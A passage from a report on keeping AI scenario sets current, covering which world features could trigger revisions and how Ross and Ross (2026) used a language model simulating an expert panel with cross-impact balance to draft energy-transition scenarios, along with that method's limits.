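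CFG built its scenarios from nine features of the world, each either true or false. Changes in these features could trigger revisions, although CFG did not write them for this purpose. One feature is true if anyone has published the weights of a model trained with more than 10²⁷ calculations. Another is true if at least 20 countries or regions, including the US, the EU and China, have a binding agreement that restricts the most powerful AI. Researchers could check both. If the first came true, the maintainer would have to review every scenario that assumed it would not.

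Other features on the list would make poor triggers. One is whether there is a known method that reliably gives AI its developer's goals, even when people can no longer judge the AI's work. Experts would argue for years over whether anyone had found such a method. Another is whether AI could speed up AI research at least threefold, even if no one uses it that way. Outsiders could hardly check this without a company's help.

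Triggers also miss developments their authors did not foresee, so a yearly review would still be needed to check whether the set lacks a future that now looks possible. The review need not produce a new version.

### Faster drafting with simulated experts

AI could shorten the work of developing scenarios. Ross and Ross (2026), in *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, had a language model play a panel of experts and produce scenarios for Germany's energy transition up to 2050. They write that their method can produce a new set of consistent scenarios "in days instead of months".

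Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview simulated five experts with different specialities, who debated and then had to agree. They picked 15 factors, such as public acceptance and the cost of technology, and gave each three possible states, such as low, medium and high. For every pair of factors, they scored how strongly each state of one supports or hinders each state of the other, from −3 to +3. This required 1,890 scores, close to the 1,820 judgments Mengesha and colleagues would need from human experts for their full set of AI crises.

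A method called cross-impact balance then uses the scores to find combinations that fit together. A scenario passes only if every factor is in its best-supported state, the one with the highest total score. Suppose that very capable AI adds 2 points to wide adoption and subtracts 1 from narrow adoption, while strict liability laws subtract 3 from wide adoption and add 2 to narrow adoption. Wide adoption then totals −1 and narrow adoption +1, so a consistent scenario with very capable AI and strict laws has narrow adoption.

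Ross and Ross ran the system 10,000 times with random disturbances to see which futures came up often and which survived small changes in the scores. Ten simulated stakeholders, including industry, unions and consumers, chose one of four candidate pathways, and three simulated modellers turned it into figures. The transcripts run to more than 250,000 words, a record few human workshops leave, so anyone can look up why the panel gave a particular score.

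The paper has not been peer reviewed, and its single demonstration cannot show whether a panel of real experts would have reached similar results. One model played all the experts, so their disagreements may be much narrower than those between people. Ross and Ross point out that scenarios can pass the consistency test and still make a poor story. In the chosen pathway, climate policy tightens sharply in 2045 because of a random draw, and the panel had instructions to prefer pathways that reach net zero.

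The method is also limited because it looks for combinations that settle into a stable state. Ross and Ross acknowledge that it doesn't model breaks in which the system itself changes. An AI set would most need the method to handle such breaks, for example if AI began to speed up its own development.

Simulated panels would not remove the slowest step, consultation, either. ScenarioMIP's consultation took eleven months because people had to read drafts and respond, and governments would be unlikely to accept a set that only a language model had reviewed. An AI company would also have a conflict of interest if its model were used to choose futures for the set, even if nobody at the company intervened.

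A maintainer could still use the method for smaller jobs. When a trigger goes off, a simulated panel could draft several replacements within days, with reasoning for each, and human reviewers could spend their time deciding which to keep. If the maintainer ran the same task on models from several companies, reviewers could start with the scores that differed between models.
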